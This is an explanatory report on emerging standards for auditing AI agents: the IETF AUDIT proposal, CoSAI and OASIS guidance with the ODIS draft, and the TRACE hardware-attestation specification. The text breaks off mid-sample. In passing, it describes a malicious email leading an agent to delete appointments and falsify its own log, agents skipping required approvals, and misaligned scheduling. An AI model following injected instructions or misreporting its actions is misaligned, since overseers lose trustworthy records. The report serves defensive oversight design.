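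Birkholz (2026) reposted the charter on 20 May under the subject line *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, where much of the discussion took place. The charter lists four outputs: an informational document on the architecture, standards for the content of audit records, standards for carrying audit information in protocols such as HTTP and OAuth, and guidance on deployment. It excludes auditing policies and compliance frameworks. The group would define how to record that agent-42 deleted three events, but not whether a company must record the deletion or how long it must keep the record.

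The main objection was that other groups already work on much of this. Thomas Fossati of Linaro saw "quite a lot of overlap" with the OAuth, SCITT and RATS groups and with WIMSE, which develops ways for running programs to prove their identity to each other. He thought the overlap was both good and bad, and suggested showing the charter to all four groups. Kühlewind and Birkholz did so within hours. They told the OAuth group that AUDIT would probably depend on its work. At a WIMSE meeting on 3 June, Michael Richardson remarked that a proposal under discussion seemed to overlap with the AUDIT charter (IETF chat log, 2026).

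Kühlewind's BoF request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), limits the overlap by listing only one entirely new item, the data model for records. The rest would be rules for using RATS and SCITT in audits, an extension to HTTP and possibly one to OAuth. The drawback is that AUDIT would depend on other groups' schedules. The September version of the architecture lists ten Internet-Drafts among its essential references. One of them, SCITT, had already become an RFC, but the other nine, from the OAuth and WIMSE groups, were still in progress.

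Dick Brooks (2026) asked how users, agents and services would prove who they are. Kühlewind replied on 28 May that AUDIT would not define new identity mechanisms, and she added a sentence to the charter to make this clear. Brooks agreed with that limit but wanted an identifier that anyone could use, and suggested his own.

This answer avoids duplicating work, but it makes AUDIT depend on a question the other groups haven't settled. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed in November how OAuth's identifiers don't clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. If "agent-42" names a product with a thousand running copies, an audit record with that name doesn't show which copy created the event.

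Kieran Sweeney (2026), who is building a tool for delegating credentials, pointed out that a consumer's agent may shop on dozens of retail sites that don't offer OAuth. The agent logs in and gets a session cookie, as a browser does, and the retailer may never learn that an agent was involved. Sweeney wanted AUDIT to include a receipt that works without OAuth, and guidance on delegation chains in which some steps rely on cookies or other credentials. Kühlewind replied that composing delegation chains was out of scope, but that the architecture should also work with other forms of authorisation. The September version still bases authority and delegation on OAuth and its extensions, so Sweeney's case remains largely unresolved.

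### Declined in July, discussed in November

Kühlewind filed the BoF request on 22 May and revised it twice in the following week. The request was for a session that could lead directly to a working group, with Yaroslav Rosomakho as the proposed chair and an expected audience of 100. Pam Dingle of Microsoft joined Kühlewind and Birkholz as a proponent.

The IETF declined the request on 6 July. The entry in its history of the request (2026) includes no explanation. The IETF was still considering other work on agents, and three of the five BoFs at its July meeting concerned agent communication and coordination.

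Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised architecture on 7 September. They removed "AI" from the title and now describe the system as suitable for any complex work that programs delegate to each other, with AI agents as the main use. This could make the overlap with OAuth and WIMSE harder to avoid, because both already deal with ordinary programs. Other changes narrow the proposal, which now covers only auditing after the event and leaves out using records to stop a running agent. It also groups the planned specifications under six headings, whereas the May version listed at least 11 separate items.

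The IETF held an AUDIT BoF, scheduled for 90 minutes, at its San Francisco meeting of 14–20 November. Kühlewind was to present the architecture, followed by Jonathan Rosenberg on end users, Warren Kumari on companies that set up cloud services, and Nick Steele on auditing audio and text. The longest item on the agenda was half an hour of open discussion about the scope and charter. The agenda excluded presentations of drafts with particular solutions.

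### Who records what

The architecture has three main parties: the user, the agent, and the service or tool the agent calls. Each records its own part of the interaction. For the calendar event, the user's side records the request, agent-42 records its call to the calendar service, and the calendar service records what it received. Kühlewind and Birkholz require the service's record to describe the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reports. If agent-42 reports creating one event but its request deleted three, the two records will conflict, giving the auditor a reason to investigate.

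The three sets of records may be less independent than they appear. The app in which user-123 typed the request creates the record of it. If the operator of agent-42 also runs that app, the operator supplies two of the three sets, and only the calendar service's records can be used to check the operator's.

Users can express what they want in a prompt, an approval or a signed grant. An ordinary prompt is weak evidence because the operator has the only copy. A signed grant, such as Nelson's delegation receipt, would be stronger evidence, provided the key belonged to the user.

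All these records go to an auditing service, which converts them to a standard form, signs them with its own key and stores them. It can also add remote attestation and register the records in a transparency log. Separate companies can run these parts.

### The audit context

The records end up linked because each request carries an "audit context", a small set of identifiers that every party copies into its own records. Kühlewind and Birkholz have not chosen a format, but one option is a group of HTTP headers. For the call to the calendar service, they might look like this:

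```
Audit-Trace-ID:         trace-abc
Audit-Parent-ID:        int-001
Audit-Actor:            agent-42
Audit-On-Behalf-Of:     user-123
Audit-Delegation-Chain: user-123, agent-42
```

A sixth header would refer to the permission in force. As in W3C's Trace Context, the trace ID stays the same at every step, and the parent ID identifies the previous step's record. An auditor can collect every record marked trace-abc and use the parent IDs to arrange them into a tree, with user-123's request at the root. No central system has to match the records, but if one service fails to pass the context on, everything after it is missing from the tree.

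Any program on the route could also alter a plain header. The alternative is to put the context inside the OAuth access token. Authorisation servers sign many of these tokens, and an agent could not change the context in a signed token unnoticed. But the parent ID changes with every step, and a token is usually used for many calls, so the agent would need a new token for each step or have to send the parent ID separately.

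The architecture has two versions of the delegation chain. The last header contains a plain list, which the parties copy into their records. The token contains a cryptographically protected version, which the records do not repeat. If the token has expired and nobody has kept it, the auditor has only a list of names that any of the parties could have written. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave the method for reconciling the two chains to a later specification.

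The sample token in the AUDIT proposal doesn't yet match its description. According to the proposal, the token's subject is the user and a separate claim holds the protected chain, but the sample has agent-42 as the subject and no such claim. Its expiry time also works out to 14 May 2024, two years before the event. The samples are meant only as illustrations, with placeholder field names, but these errors matter to anyone who builds a prototype from them.

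### The four record types

The draft proposes four types of record. The calendar example includes samples of three of them and refers to two interaction records without showing them:

| Record | Type | Time | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int-001 | Interaction | Not shown | Not shown | The exchange that led to the calendar event |
| act-456 | Action | 10:00 | int-001 | agent-42 calls create_event for user-123 with the scope calendar.write, which expires at 11:00 |
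| del-789 | Delegation | 10:01 | act-456 | agent-42 lets agent-sub-1 send email until 10:30 |
| auth-001 | Authorisation transition | 10:02 | int-002 | user-123 approves a change from calendar.read to calendar.read and calendar.write |

**Interaction records** cover prompts, the model's responses, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents. The main candidate for their format is Birkholz, Heldt and Steele's session record. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want these records to show when an agent should have asked a person for approval but didn't. The agent is unlikely to report this itself, so somebody else would have to compare its actions with the rules.

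**Action records** describe a call to a tool or service at the point where it took effect. They can include remote attestation of the machine or note that none was available. The draft is unclear about who writes them. In one passage, the agent writes action records and the service writes "service records", which are not among the four types. Another passage places the action record at the boundary of the service. The difference matters to user-123 because the agent can record only what it sent and what reply it got, while the calendar service can check whether the event exists. The sample has no signature and no field for the recorder, although a planned specification would list the recorder separately from the agent.

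**Delegation records** show who passed authority to whom, its scope and any limits. In the example, agent-42 gives a second agent a 29-minute permission to send email. No party may remove or reorder the earlier parties in the chain. A sub-agent is supposed to receive narrower permissions than the agent that called it, but none of the samples shows that agent-42 had permission to send email. An auditor with only these records would have to treat the delegation as suspicious.

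**Authorisation transition records** describe changes in what an agent is allowed to do. They cover the first grant, extra permissions that a user approves partway through, reductions when an agent exchanges one token for another, revocations and expiry. Each record contains the old state, the new state, the cause of the change and the person or system responsible.

### What agent-42 was allowed to do at 10:00

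To find the permission in force at a given moment, the auditor puts the transition records in order and takes the new state from the last one before that moment. In the draft's own example, user-123 approved calendar.write at 10:02, and the record of that approval gives the earlier state as calendar.read alone. By this method, agent-42 was not allowed to create an event at 10:00, but the action record lists it as allowed.

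Kühlewind and Birkholz probably wrote the samples separately and did not intend them as one sequence, but the architecture should reveal this kind of conflict. The action record looks correct on its own. Only comparing the records shows that either the agent acted two minutes too early or one of the records is wrong.

With an approval at 09:58 instead, a consistent set of transitions might look like this:

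```
09:00  first grant    none                -> calendar.read
09:58  user approval  calendar.read       -> calendar.read + calendar.write
11:00  expiry         calendar.read
                      + calendar.write    -> calendar.read
```

At 10:00 the agent could read and write, so it was allowed to create the event. At noon it could only read.

Because each record repeats the previous state, the auditor can also detect some omissions. If the record of the 09:58 approval were missing, the first record would end with calendar.read and the next would begin with calendar.read and calendar.write, so the auditor could tell that a record was missing. Like a hash chain, though, this check can't detect records missing from the end. If user-123 withdrew the permission at 09:59 and the operator dropped that record and everything after it, the auditor would conclude that agent-42 still had write access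 at 10:00.

A permission's expiry is also easy to miss because nobody has to do anything when it happens. The sample approval contains no expiry time, so either a system must record the expiry at 11:00 or the auditor must find the time elsewhere, such as in the action record.

The method also depends on the services' clocks agreeing. If the authorisation server records an approval at 10:00:01 and the calendar service records the event at 10:00:00, the event appears to precede its approval, though it may not have. Parent IDs could settle the order if the action record listed the approval as its parent, but in the example the two refer to different interaction records.

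### Attestation and logging are optional

An auditing system can use remote attestation, a transparency log, both or neither. With neither, the auditor can only check the signatures and compare the parties' accounts.

Some passages are stricter. In one, the auditing service registers records in a log before they leave the operator's systems. Another requires attestation and registration for "consequential" records, or registration as soon as the network allows. Kühlewind and Birkholz do not define "consequential", so a company might decide that deleting three calendar events does not qualify.

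The AUDIT proposal is more cautious about logs in its security analysis than elsewhere. It first describes a transparency log as one that cannot show different histories to different auditors, but the security analysis advises anyone worried about a compromised log to register records in several logs and check that the logs agree. It also advises a second, independent check of attestation evidence to guard against a compromised verifier.

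### Why the recorder should be independent of the agent

An agent's log of its own actions is useful for fixing faults, but Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that it cannot settle a dispute with an outsider, because it comes from the party under suspicion. The auditor should not have to trust the agent at all.

This matters even when the operator is honest. Suppose a malicious email leads agent-42 to delete a week of appointments. If agent-42 also writes the log, the same email could instruct it to omit the deletions or describe them as routine clean-up. A separate recorder that sees the agent's calls does not follow the email's instructions.

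Tom Sato (2026), who heads the Japanese company MyAuberge, considered this question central to the charter and proposed his own draft as part of the answer. In his design, a separate program called a governance kernel creates and signs the records, and neither the agent nor the operator should be able to suppress them. Remote attestation would tie the kernel's signing key to a protected environment. But an operator could still run another copy of the agent on a machine without the kernel, unless the calendar service refused requests without the kernel's evidence.

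The AUDIT draft is less strict. It states that accountability requires an independent auditing service, but also lets the computer running the agent act as the recorder because this is easier to set up. To reduce the risk of collusion in that case, the operator should either use an independent recorder or register the records in a transparency log. The log is less effective because it also preserves records that were false from the start.

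The September version adds another arrangement, in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. The agents can use their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in each operator than an external store would. It still has some value if the agents belong to different companies, because the second company has a copy that the first cannot edit. If agent-42 and its sub-agent have the same operator, the exchange adds no protection.

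Agents that sign records themselves must use a key tied to a credential that is normally short-lived, never a long-lived shared key. A thief who steals today's key then cannot backdate records to last month, as long as the auditor knows when each key was valid. Somebody has to keep a list of all the expired keys, however, or the auditor can't check old signatures.

### What the architecture does not solve

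Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that their architecture does not solve. One is a hostile service that refuses to record what happened. The architecture relies on services' records to confirm what is in the audit store, so if the calendar service keeps none, the auditor has only the agent's account. Services that aren't hostile might not keep these records either. Sweeney's retailers, for example, may not know that they are dealing with an agent and have little reason to adopt a new record format.

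Another is collusion across all the roles. If the operator and those running the calendar service, the auditing service and the log agree on a false account, every signature will be valid and every record will match. This is easier when one company fills several of these roles. A large software company might well provide the assistant, the calendar, the authorisation server and the storage for audit records, and the auditor would then be comparing that company's records with each other. An outside log would at least prevent the company from rewriting the records after user-123 complained.

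The third is the model's alignment, or whether it pursues the goals its users intend. Agent-42 could use its permission to write to the calendar to book meetings at times that suit the other guests rather than user-123. Every step would be validly authorised and accurately recorded. An auditor who compared the request with the outcome might notice the problem, but could not use the architecture to find out why the model did it or to prevent it from happening again.

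### How linked records expose people

The identifiers that help an auditor also help anyone who wants to track a person's activities. Suppose user-123 asks agent-42 to arrange a clinic appointment, add it to the calendar and order a taxi. The clinic, the calendar service and the taxi company all receive the same trace ID. If the clinic and the taxi company compare their logs, they can match the journey to the appointment, and so can a data broker that buys both logs. The trace ID links only the steps of one task, but the delegation chain starts with "user-123" every time, so it can connect tasks over months or years.

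The context also reveals information about the operator. A company that receives a request can see that it belongs to a larger task, which parties took part earlier and roughly how large the task is. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that people already use ordinary tracing data to profile accounts and gather information before an attack.

They suggest several remedies for the identifiers:

- The agent can use a different identifier for each service, so that user-123 is "a7" to the clinic and "k3" to the taxi company. They recommend this only where nobody needs to link the records. An auditor does need to, and so would have to obtain a list that matches the identifiers to each other.
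- The sender can encrypt the chain's identifier so that only a particular auditor can read it. The encrypted text must then be different for every service, because otherwise it would serve as a shared identifier itself. The sender also has to know the auditor in advance, whereas user-123's dispute began a week after the event.
- When a request leaves a company, the company can replace the delegation chain with a meaningless code and keep the key to the code in its own audit store. Outsiders then learn much less, but the auditor has to rely on that store to reveal who was in the chain. If the operator runs the store, this brings back some of the trust that the architecture was supposed to remove.

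A transparency log may have more readers than the original conversation, so the content of the records needs separate protection. Later specifications must let an operator register only a hash and keep the text elsewhere. Tool call results should also appear as hashes where possible, and otherwise the format should allow encryption for a particular auditor. Even a hash in a log reveals that an interaction took place and roughly when. The proposal leaves rules for redacting and deleting records to the planned deployment guidance.

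Flanagan worries about the same kind of linking, though she is writing about agent identifiers in general and not this draft. She gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That instruction reveals far more than a record of visits to airline websites would. No company involved in the booking needs all of this information, but if identifiers work across services, someone may be able to assemble it. Flanagan compares this to the tracking of people across websites, which others have spent years trying to limit.

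She also points out that a service can often check that an agent has permission without identifying who gave it. The calendar service has to identify the user to change the right calendar, but a website with train times doesn't need to identify user-123. The AUDIT samples include the user's identifier in the chain in readable form, and the draft has no rule for leaving it out when a service doesn't need it.

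Yet Flanagan considers liability perhaps the strongest reason to identify agents. To assign liability, someone must be able to connect the action to the person and the permission. The services could hold that connection in a form that only an auditor can read. Encrypting the chain's identifier comes closest to this, since each service would keep a copy made at the time of the event, which the operator could not later change. This would work for user-123 only if the parties had agreed beforehand who could act as the auditor, and the charter leaves such policies to others.

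## CoSAI and OASIS: guidance and an identity and delegation standard

The proposed AUDIT charter leaves others to decide which actions a company has to record. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has published advice on what companies that run agents should log, how they should identify each agent, and how permissions should pass from one party to another. CoSAI is also developing the Open Delegation and Identity Standard (ODIS), which is meant to let companies check the identity and authority of each other's agents.

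### Who pays and who decides

CoSAI is an OASIS Open Project. Anyone may contribute to such a project without paying, but its sponsors hold most of the votes. Venables, Google Cloud's security chief, named Amazon, Anthropic, Chainguard, Cisco and Cohere among the founding members in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. By January 2026 the top tier of sponsors included EY, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026). Zenity, a security company that joined in a lower tier, puts the total at more than 45 sponsors.

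Each sponsor, whatever its tier, may appoint one voting member to the Project Governing Board, and the Technical Steering Committee also has a vote. CoSAI lists David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as the board's co-chairs, and J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as co-chairs of the steering committee.

CoSAI does its technical work in four workstreams, which cover the software supply chain for AI, preparing security teams for AI-related attacks, risk governance, and secure design for agents. The agent papers and ODIS come from the last, Workstream 4. A proposal to this workstream starts as a post on GitHub. If nobody objects within three days, the chairs decide whether to take it on. CoSAI calls these proposals RFCs, but they are unrelated to the IETF's RFC series.

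### From a white paper to an OASIS Standard

CoSAI's main publications are white papers, which are not standards. Its template for them ends with a notice that the document is a "Non-Standards Track Work Product". OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) set out a separate route for specifications, with a vote at each step:

| Document | Who approves it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| White paper | The governing board or the steering committee | None of the steps below |
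| Release | The governing board | 14 days' notice to contributors, then a vote or a call for consensus |
| Project Specification Draft | The governing board, with at least two sponsors on it | The same notice and decision as for a Release |
| Project Specification | The governing board, by special majority | 14 days' notice and a check by OASIS's administrator before the ballot |
| OASIS Standard | The governing board by special majority, then OASIS's wider membership | Three statements of use and a public review |

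A special majority requires at least two thirds of the voting members to vote yes and no more than a quarter to vote no, according to OASIS Open's *Special Majority*. On a board with 40 voting members, 27 yes votes could be enough, but 11 no votes would block a specification even if the other 29 members voted yes.

With 14 days' notice and a seven-day electronic ballot, an approved draft could become a Project Specification in as little as three weeks. Making it an OASIS Standard depends on people outside the board, so CoSAI's sponsors cannot do it alone. Three organisations have to state that they have used the specification, and the Open Project Rules then require a public review and a "call for consent". OASIS Open's handbook page *OASIS Standard Approval Ballots* instead describes a 14-day ballot in which each member organisation has one vote.

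OASIS makes the standards route optional for its projects. The board can approve specifications only within the scope of the project's charter, and it may later clarify or narrow that scope but not widen it. CoSAI's stated focus is building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely, which would probably cover a format for agent records.

The board approved CoSAI's MCP paper on 8 January 2026, and the steering committee approved the identity paper on 20 March. Only the board may approve Releases and specifications, so the committee's approval could not make the identity paper a Release or a specification.

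### Logging tool calls: the MCP paper

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts the threats to systems that use MCP into 12 categories. CoSAI puts the total at almost 40, although its numbered list ends at 34. The last category is insufficient logging, monitoring and auditability. It includes "invisible agent activity", in which an agent or server carries out malicious actions that look like part of a normal workflow.

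The paper's broadest requirement on records is that "all requests should be traceable across the entire execution chain", from the user or the first agent, through any servers in between, to the tool that carried out the action.

CoSAI also recommends logging at three points: the application that contains the AI model, the MCP client inside it, and the MCP server that offers the tools. Each should be able to record the tools the agent chose, the parameters it used, and the prompt it was responding to. For the disputed calendar event, such a log would contain the title, the guests and user-123's request. Farley's and Toraman's receipts leave these out or replace them with hashes. But an MCP server normally receives only the tool call, so it could not record the prompt unless the client sent it. If the calendar company runs that server, the operator would still have the only copy of the prompt.

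Companies can log at a gateway between clients and servers instead of building logging into every component. ScopeBlind's software produces its receipts at such a gateway.

The advice on delegation affects what the logs can show. Suppose agent-42's MCP server forwards user-123's own OAuth token to the calendar service. The request then appears to come from user-123, and the service's log may contain no sign of an agent. CoSAI says servers should not forward users' tokens but exchange each one for a new token, using the OAuth extension that can name both the user and the agent. CoSAI's blog post *After RSAC 2026 the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking* (2026) calls forwarded tokens the most common mistake the Workstream 4 team sees in working MCP systems. It adds that most companies cannot trace an authorisation back through the steps that led to it.

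The paper also calls for "immutable records of actions and authorizations", and gives a company's record of token exchanges as an example. It recommends OpenTelemetry for linking actions from end to end. Whoever stores OpenTelemetry data can change it, so a company that followed this advice would also need a way to make its records immutable, and CoSAI does not specify one.

### Reconstructing what an agent did: the identity paper

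CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) has stricter wording. It uses capitalised MUST and SHOULD, as standards do, for requirements and recommendations. The main ones on records and delegation are:

- Organisations MUST be able to reconstruct which agents existed, what they were allowed to do, which delegations they held and what they did, "using immutable logs and lineage".
- An agent's own permissions MUST be distinct from those it uses for somebody else, and "delegation chains MUST remain visible in credentials and logs".
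- When one agent delegates to another, the permissions SHOULD narrow. They MUST NOT exceed those of the party that delegates.
- If someone revokes a delegation, every later delegation that depends on it SHOULD also become invalid.
- Organisations MUST log the creation, updating and retirement of agents in immutable stores.

Because this is a white paper, companies don't have to follow these rules, and it includes no test of whether they comply.

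An appendix lists what a log should contain for each significant action. For the calendar event, an entry might look like this:

```
event type:           action.executed
agent ID:             agent-42
subject ID:           user-123
tenant, environment:  example-co, production
resource and action:  calendar.service, create_event
decision and reason:  allow, scope covers the action
scope:                calendar.write
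policy version:       14
attestation_state:    passed
correlation_id:       workflow-204
```

The tenant is the customer or organisation whose data the system keeps separate from everyone else's. The correlation ID links this entry to others from the same workflow, much as a trace ID does.

This checklist includes much of the same information as an action record in Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture, but it does not define a record format. It does not set the type of each field or the order of the bytes, and it has no signature. CoSAI recommends that companies fit the fields into existing security log formats, such as the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) and the Common Event Format (CEF). It recommends putting new fields, such as the delegation path, into extension fields until those formats support them.

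Two companies that follow the appendix could therefore produce logs that don't match. CoSAI's own examples differ from its list. One sample query searches for actions by "originating_principal", but the list calls the user the subject. Another sorts events by delegation depth, which isn't on the list. The list also omits the time of the action, which several queries need. An established log format would normally supply the time, but nothing specifies how to write the delegation path.

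### Could an auditor check a decision?

The paper's main example is an agent that processes invoices and may make small payments by itself. A sample rule lets it pay if the agent has the right role, the user is an accounts payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and the risk score is below 70.

Suppose the agent pays 4,000 to a supplier that later turns out to be fraudulent. The log would include the names of the analyst and the agent, and the auditor could use the policy version to find the rule. The amount might appear in the detailed OAuth permissions that CoSAI wants companies to log. But CoSAI's list has no field for the risk score or the version of the supplier list. Unless the software included these in the reason for its decision, the auditor could not rerun the rule and would have to accept that the payment had passed.

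The auditor might not be able to identify the agent either. CoSAI warns that shared accounts hide who acted, and the first phase of its adoption plan eliminates them. But the paper also describes a "crew" arrangement, in which agents that work together share one service account with a label for the group. If five agents share an account, the log shows that one of them made the payment but not which one. Elsewhere CoSAI recommends a separate identity for every running copy of an agent, which would solve this.

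The paper describes its logs as immutable or tamper-evident, but it does not require signatures, hash chains or an outside log. A company could meet that description with storage that prevents staff from editing old entries, but an outsider still could not tell whether the log was complete or true.

The papers were written for a company that wants to keep control of its own agents. Its security team can reasonably trust the company's log server, but User-123's auditor cannot, because the auditor works for another company. CoSAI also wants each tenant's audit logs kept in a separate store that other tenants cannot search. This protects privacy, but the auditor would then depend on the operator to export the right entries.

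CoSAI requires one signed document, a "trust assertion", when authority crosses between tenants. It must list the scope and duration of access, and both tenants must agree to the delegation. An auditor could use the assertion as evidence of the permission, though the paper doesn't define its format.

CoSAI's earliest agent document, the *Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems* (July 2025), explains part of the need for these logs. In the announcement, CoSAI warns companies against relying on people to approve each step, because approvals slow agents down and tired reviewers stop paying attention. The fewer actions people approve in advance, the more a company depends on records to find mistakes afterwards. *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026) describes the principles as a statement of intent and the two later papers, on MCP and identity,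 as the more detailed layers, so the details of logging are in those papers.

### Provenance for models

Workstream 1 is extending SLSA, the scheme that grades evidence about how software was built, to AI development. It is also extending the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices from the US standards agency NIST. CoSAI's *Security Guidance* page lists a September 2025 publication on signing models.

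A company that downloads a signed model's weights can check that they are the ones the developer released. An auditor can use the signature to trace where agent-42's model came from, but not to find out what agent-42 did to the calendar.

The identity paper connects the two. An operator can require each agent to present a signed "model manifest" when it runs. An attestation engine compares the manifest with the model the software has loaded. If they don't match, the system blocks the agent from high-impact actions and begins to revoke its access. The attestation field in the log could then show that an approved model was running when agent-42 created the event.

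How much this proves depends on what the manifest contains, and the paper is inconsistent about that. The glossary includes a hash of the model, which would reveal any change to the weights, but the main text lists only the model's identifier, version and provider. A manifest with just those three would not reveal that the model had been retrained, which is also a weakness of Nelson's model commitment.

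### ODIS: connecting the principal, the permission and the running agent

CoSAI held a working session on ODIS in August 2026 (CoSAI, 2026). The draft is meant to connect the principal an agent represents, the authority the agent received, and the instance of the agent that is acting.

At 10:00 the calendar service receives a request to create an event. It must verify that the request was made for user-123, that the permission covers calendar.write until 11:00, and that the request comes from the copy of agent-42 that received this permission. If the service cannot verify the running copy, a thief could steal the permission and use it from another machine. If it can identify the copy but not the principal, it might change the wrong person's calendar. If it can identify both but cannot check the permission, agent-42 could delete events when user-123 had agreed only to new ones.

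ODIS builds on four existing technologies. OpenID Connect lets a service confirm who has logged in, and OAuth carries the permission. SPIFFE gives a running program a cryptographic identity. SCIM is a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across different companies' systems. CoSAI describes ODIS as a vendor-neutral architecture that works "across enterprise trust domains", meaning between organisations that run separate identity systems.

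These technologies already provide most of what is needed. An exchanged OAuth token identifies the principal and specifies the permission, and SPIFFE can identify the running copy more clearly than OAuth's identifiers do. Another OAuth extension, which CoSAI recommends in its MCP paper, ties a token to a private key so that someone who steals only the token cannot use it. A common standard would have to specify how to combine these so that the calendar company interprets the operator's credentials as the operator intended.

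CoSAI's description of ODIS covers identity, delegation and governance, but does not mention a record of completed actions. A service could use ODIS to decide whether to let agent-42 create the event. If someone kept the credentials, they might later help show that agent-42 had permission, but they would not show what it did.

ODIS also differs from Nelson's delegation receipt, which user-123 signs personally. If ODIS leaves the signing to the authorisation server, as OAuth normally does, the evidence of user-123's consent will still depend on that server's records.

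### The status of ODIS

Despite its name, ODIS is not yet a standard. CoSAI described it as a draft on GitHub and asked for comments and trial implementations. Participants at the session on 28 August saw two live demonstrations. The discussion was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot tell which companies supported or criticised the draft. CoSAI reports no vote on the draft, which would have to pass every step in the table above to become an OASIS Standard.

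CoSAI calls ODIS an "open community effort" and does not say who first proposed it. In early June 2026, CoSAI listed 11 repositories on GitHub, none of them for ODIS. The draft may have been in Workstream 4's general repository then, or CoSAI may have published it later.

ODIS also overlaps with work at the IETF. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a model for identifying agents and checking their permissions, based on OAuth and the WIMSE group's architecture. It describes how to apply or extend existing standards and doesn't define new protocols. Its five authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity and OpenAI. Zscaler is also a top-tier CoSAI sponsor, and the co-author who works there, Yaroslav Rosomakho, was the proposed chair of the AUDIT session that the IETF declined in July. These links could help the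 groups coordinate. Without coordination, companies may face two overlapping descriptions of how to combine the same technologies.

### No action receipts so far

Neither CoSAI's agent papers nor its account of ODIS proposes a signed action receipt. The closest proposal in Workstream 4 is *Agent Credentials*, which concerns signed claims about an agent, for example that it belongs to a certain company, runs a certain version of its software or has passed a security scan.

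Companies package these claims in different formats, identify agents in different ways and use different field names, so everyone who issues or checks a credential has to build custom connections. To address this, the proposal would classify the credentials, describe the standards available for each kind, and publish example implementations. It would also cover delegation chains and revocation. However, a credential describes an agent before it acts. The calendar service could use a valid credential to confirm that agent-42 had passed a scan, but the credential would still be valid if agent-42 went on to delete the wrong events.

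Farley or Toraman could bring a receipt format to CoSAI without becoming a sponsor, by signing a contributor agreement and posting a proposal. CoSAI says the agreement allows its work to advance through OASIS's stages and possibly on to ISO. But the format would need votes from a board made up almost entirely of sponsors' representatives to become a specification.

### How CoSAI took in Project CodeGuard

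Companies can donate their work to CoSAI, as Cisco did with Project CodeGuard. CodeGuard is a set of security rules and instructions for AI coding agents. Cisco made it to prevent mistakes such as passwords written into source code, weak cryptography and missing input checks.

Cisco released CodeGuard as open-source software in October 2025. OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026) announced the donation on 9 February 2026, and CodeGuard had its own repository under CoSAI by early June. Cisco was a founding member of CoSAI, and a Cisco employee co-chaired CoSAI's governing board. That co-chair also wrote CoSAI's announcement, *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI* (Santos, 2026).

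The donation moved CodeGuard under OASIS's rules, through which other companies can propose changes, but it did not make the project a standard. The governing board must make sure the project has maintainers, and it can remove those who don't do the job. Maintainers may mark old material as superseded, but nobody may delete a contribution.

A company that donated a receipt format would give up control in the same way. If the format became a Project Specification, the board could not name the company's software as the official or preferred implementation. The company might also have to change the format's name, because OASIS Open allows a trademark in the name of a project or Release only if OASIS owns the mark or its board of directors approves the use.

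## TRACE: runtime evidence backed by hardware, at the Linux Foundation

CoSAI wants companies to keep tamper-evident logs, but an outside auditor still has to trust the company that keeps them. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to reduce the need for that trust by having protected hardware attest to the software that writes the record. OPAQUE, which sells software for processing confidential data, launched the specification in June 2026. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed it, and credited AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi with developing it together.

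### Trusted execution environments

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read and change the memory of any running program, so an operator could alter a recorder while it works. In a trusted execution environment, or enclave, the processor encrypts the memory and stops the operating system and its administrators from reading or changing what runs there. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine this way. The processor can also sign an attestation report containing a measurement (a hash) of the software it loaded into the enclave. Anyone can check the signature against keys the chip's maker publishes.

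### From a tool call to a signed record

TRACE's reference implementation is a gateway called cMCP, for Confidential MCP. Like Farley's gateway, it sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a policy, but it can run inside an enclave. AgenTrust, the open-source project through which OPAQUE publishes the software, explains the process in AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026). For the calendar event it would go like this:

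1. When the gateway starts, it hashes its own code, its configuration and its policy. The processor includes the result in a signed attestation report.
2. Agent-42 sends the create_event call to the gateway instead of the calendar service.
3. The gateway applies the policy and allows the call, denies it or blanks out part of it.
4. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a hash chain inside the enclave.
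5. When the session ends, the gateway signs a TRACE record that includes the chain's last hash and its length.

Because the gateway signs the length, nobody can cut entries off the end of a session's chain unnoticed.

In June, version 0.2.0 of the gateway added only the policy's hash to the report (PyPI, *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, 2026). By October AgenTrust had added the code and configuration. This is an improvement because a modified gateway could load the approved policy and then ignore it.

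The gateway normally produces one record per session, but an operator can set it to produce one per call. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, argues in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026) that records for single calls suit the MCP version of 28 July 2026 better. That version removed sessions at the protocol level, so two calls from the same task may pass through different copies of a gateway, with neither copy handling the whole task.

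### A record for the calendar event

PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. Shortened and adapted to agent-42, it looks like this:

```
{
  "eat_profile": "tag:agentrust.io,2026:trace-v0.1",
  "iat": 1778753100,
  "subject": "spiffe://example.com/agent/agent-42",
  "model": { "provider": "example-ai",
             "model_id": "example-model-1",
             "weights_digest": "sha256:41d0..." },
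  "runtime": { "platform": "amd-sev-snp",
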